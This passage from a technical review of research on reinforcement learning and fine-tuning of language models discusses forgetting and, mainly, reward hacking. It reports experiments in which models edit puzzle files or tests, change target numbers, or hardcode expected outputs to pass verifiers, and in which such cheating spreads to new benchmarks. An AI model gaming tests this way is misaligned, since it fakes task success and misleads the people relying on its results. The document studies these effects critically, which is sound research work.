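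Other experiments complicate the claim that reinforcement learning forgets little. In the SQL experiment described earlier, GRPO lowered a Llama model's average pass@$k$ on mathematics by 8 points. Pass@$k$ includes rare successes, so it can reveal losses that ordinary accuracy misses.

Luo and colleagues attribute modest forgetting to shared reasoning between tasks rather than to closeness to the base model. They added a KL penalty that pulled the policy toward the model from before each new task. Better retention raised the final average by 5.4 points, but weaker learning of the new tasks lowered it by 5.0. Both explanations can be right, because a small change can help related tasks without affecting unrelated ones.

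### Ways of passing that spread to new tasks

With an imperfect verifier, the policy can also learn to pass without solving the task, and this behavior can carry over to unseen prompts. A trick that works on every training prompt acts like the shared weight $g$ because every prompt can reinforce it, while correct solutions differ from prompt to prompt. In the multiplication experiment, training on prompts where the verifier rejected a wrong answer also made that answer less likely on the other prompts. A trick that passes on every training prompt is never made less likely in this way, and prompts outside training can't correct it either. If this argument is right, shared weights will favor a general tendency to satisfy the verifier.

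Li and colleagues point out that exact conditioning, by contrast, leaves the share of tricks among accepted responses unchanged. If each prompt had its own weights, behavior on unseen prompts wouldn't change.

But even under this prediction, cheating can become much more common. Suppose the base model solves a problem 9% of the time, cheats 1% of the time and otherwise fails. Under $p^*$, the cheating rate is 10%. If the base model never solves the problem but cheats 1% of the time, the cheating rate under $p^*$ is 100%. So a higher rate of cheating doesn't prove that shared weights amplified it.

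In the Countdown-Code experiment, models could edit both the puzzle file and the test. Khalifa and colleagues checked the arithmetic directly and counted a response as cheating if the test passed but the arithmetic was wrong. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, did so on about 60% of puzzles, usually by changing the target number to one it could reach.

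For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating depended on the earlier supervised fine-tuning. About 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating, and after reinforcement learning the model cheated on 96% of puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of puzzles correctly. The removed examples probably also taught the model to override the test, since some of them showed the test being overridden.

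Both accounts explain part of this result. The 7B model needed to have the behavior before reinforcement learning could make it common, which is consistent with the inheritance account. But the clean run shows that the model could learn to solve most of the puzzles, and its cheating rate was close to zero when reinforcement learning began. Conditioning separately on each puzzle would produce 96% cheating only if cheating were already more likely than solving on nearly all of them. Amplification through shared weights is the more plausible explanation, although the experiment has no control with separate weights.

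Khalifa and colleagues then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that they had not used for training. They showed each model a few tests and kept the others hidden. A language model judged whether a solution cheated, for example by copying expected outputs from the visible tests. The table gives the share of cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
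|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

Reinforcement learning raised a third model, Qwen3-8B, from 3% after supervised fine-tuning to 17%. The judge's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial. The measure excludes solutions that failed the visible tests, so it could also rise if honest successes fell.

In training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated by overriding the test, while on HumanEval the models wrote the expected outputs into their solutions. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward rather than one technique. The evidence favors something broader than a single edit, but the new problems used the same task specification and input structure as the training puzzles, so a habit triggered by such prompts could also explain the result. Cheating on a second programming benchmark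 followed a similar pattern at lower rates.

Honest behavior can also carry over. Penalizing detected cheating during training on the puzzles reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. In another run, the training prompt told the model to exploit the loophole, and cheating nearly disappeared when Khalifa and colleagues removed this instruction for testing. The learned cheating evidently depended on the instruction.

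### Training without rewarding the trick

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 post, describes a case in which tricks spread even though the verifier was perfect. The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, so passing every test required a special case. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and the model cheated in 28% of responses. The experimenters kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on 146 of them without the system prompt.

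The trained model cheated more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, although none of its training solutions cheated. The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded them. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Without the system prompt, the training data taught the model to think about passing the tests when nobody had asked it to. Fine-tuning on honest solutions with the system prompt left in place reduced cheating.

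This result fits the earlier description of fine-tuning as a projection. The model generated the accepted responses under one prompt and was then trained to produce them under another, so the target differed from the success-conditioned distribution for the training prompt. Both distributions contain only honest solutions, but they give different probabilities to the reasoning. The verifier checked only the solutions, so it couldn't remove this difference.

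Fine-tuning on the same responses increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. Every model still cheated more when trained without the system prompt than with it. The post doesn't include a training run on solutions without the reasoning, which would test the proposed cause directly. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and the post states that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

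These experiments measure models' behavior, which could have different internal causes. A model might represent the checker's approval as a goal and choose whatever achieves it. Or it might have learned habits that usually earned reward, such as paying close attention to visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues note that cheating requires only a reward that a model can obtain without solving the task, not a hidden agenda. They leave open whether similar training could lead to deliberate deception.

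A reader also pointed out in a comment on the post that rewarding a response makes its written reasoning more likely but doesn't necessarily strengthen the computation that originally produced the text. Gradient steps change the weights in whatever way makes those tokens more probable. A model could therefore write about passing tests more often without acquiring the aim of passing them.

Situations where the trick no longer works would provide better evidence. For example, an experimenter could tell a model that a file comparison will detect any edited test and that detected edits earn nothing. A model that pursues approval should stop editing tests when it understands this, while one acting from simple habit might continue. Stopping wouldn't prove that the model pursues approval, though, because it could also have learned to follow such warnings.
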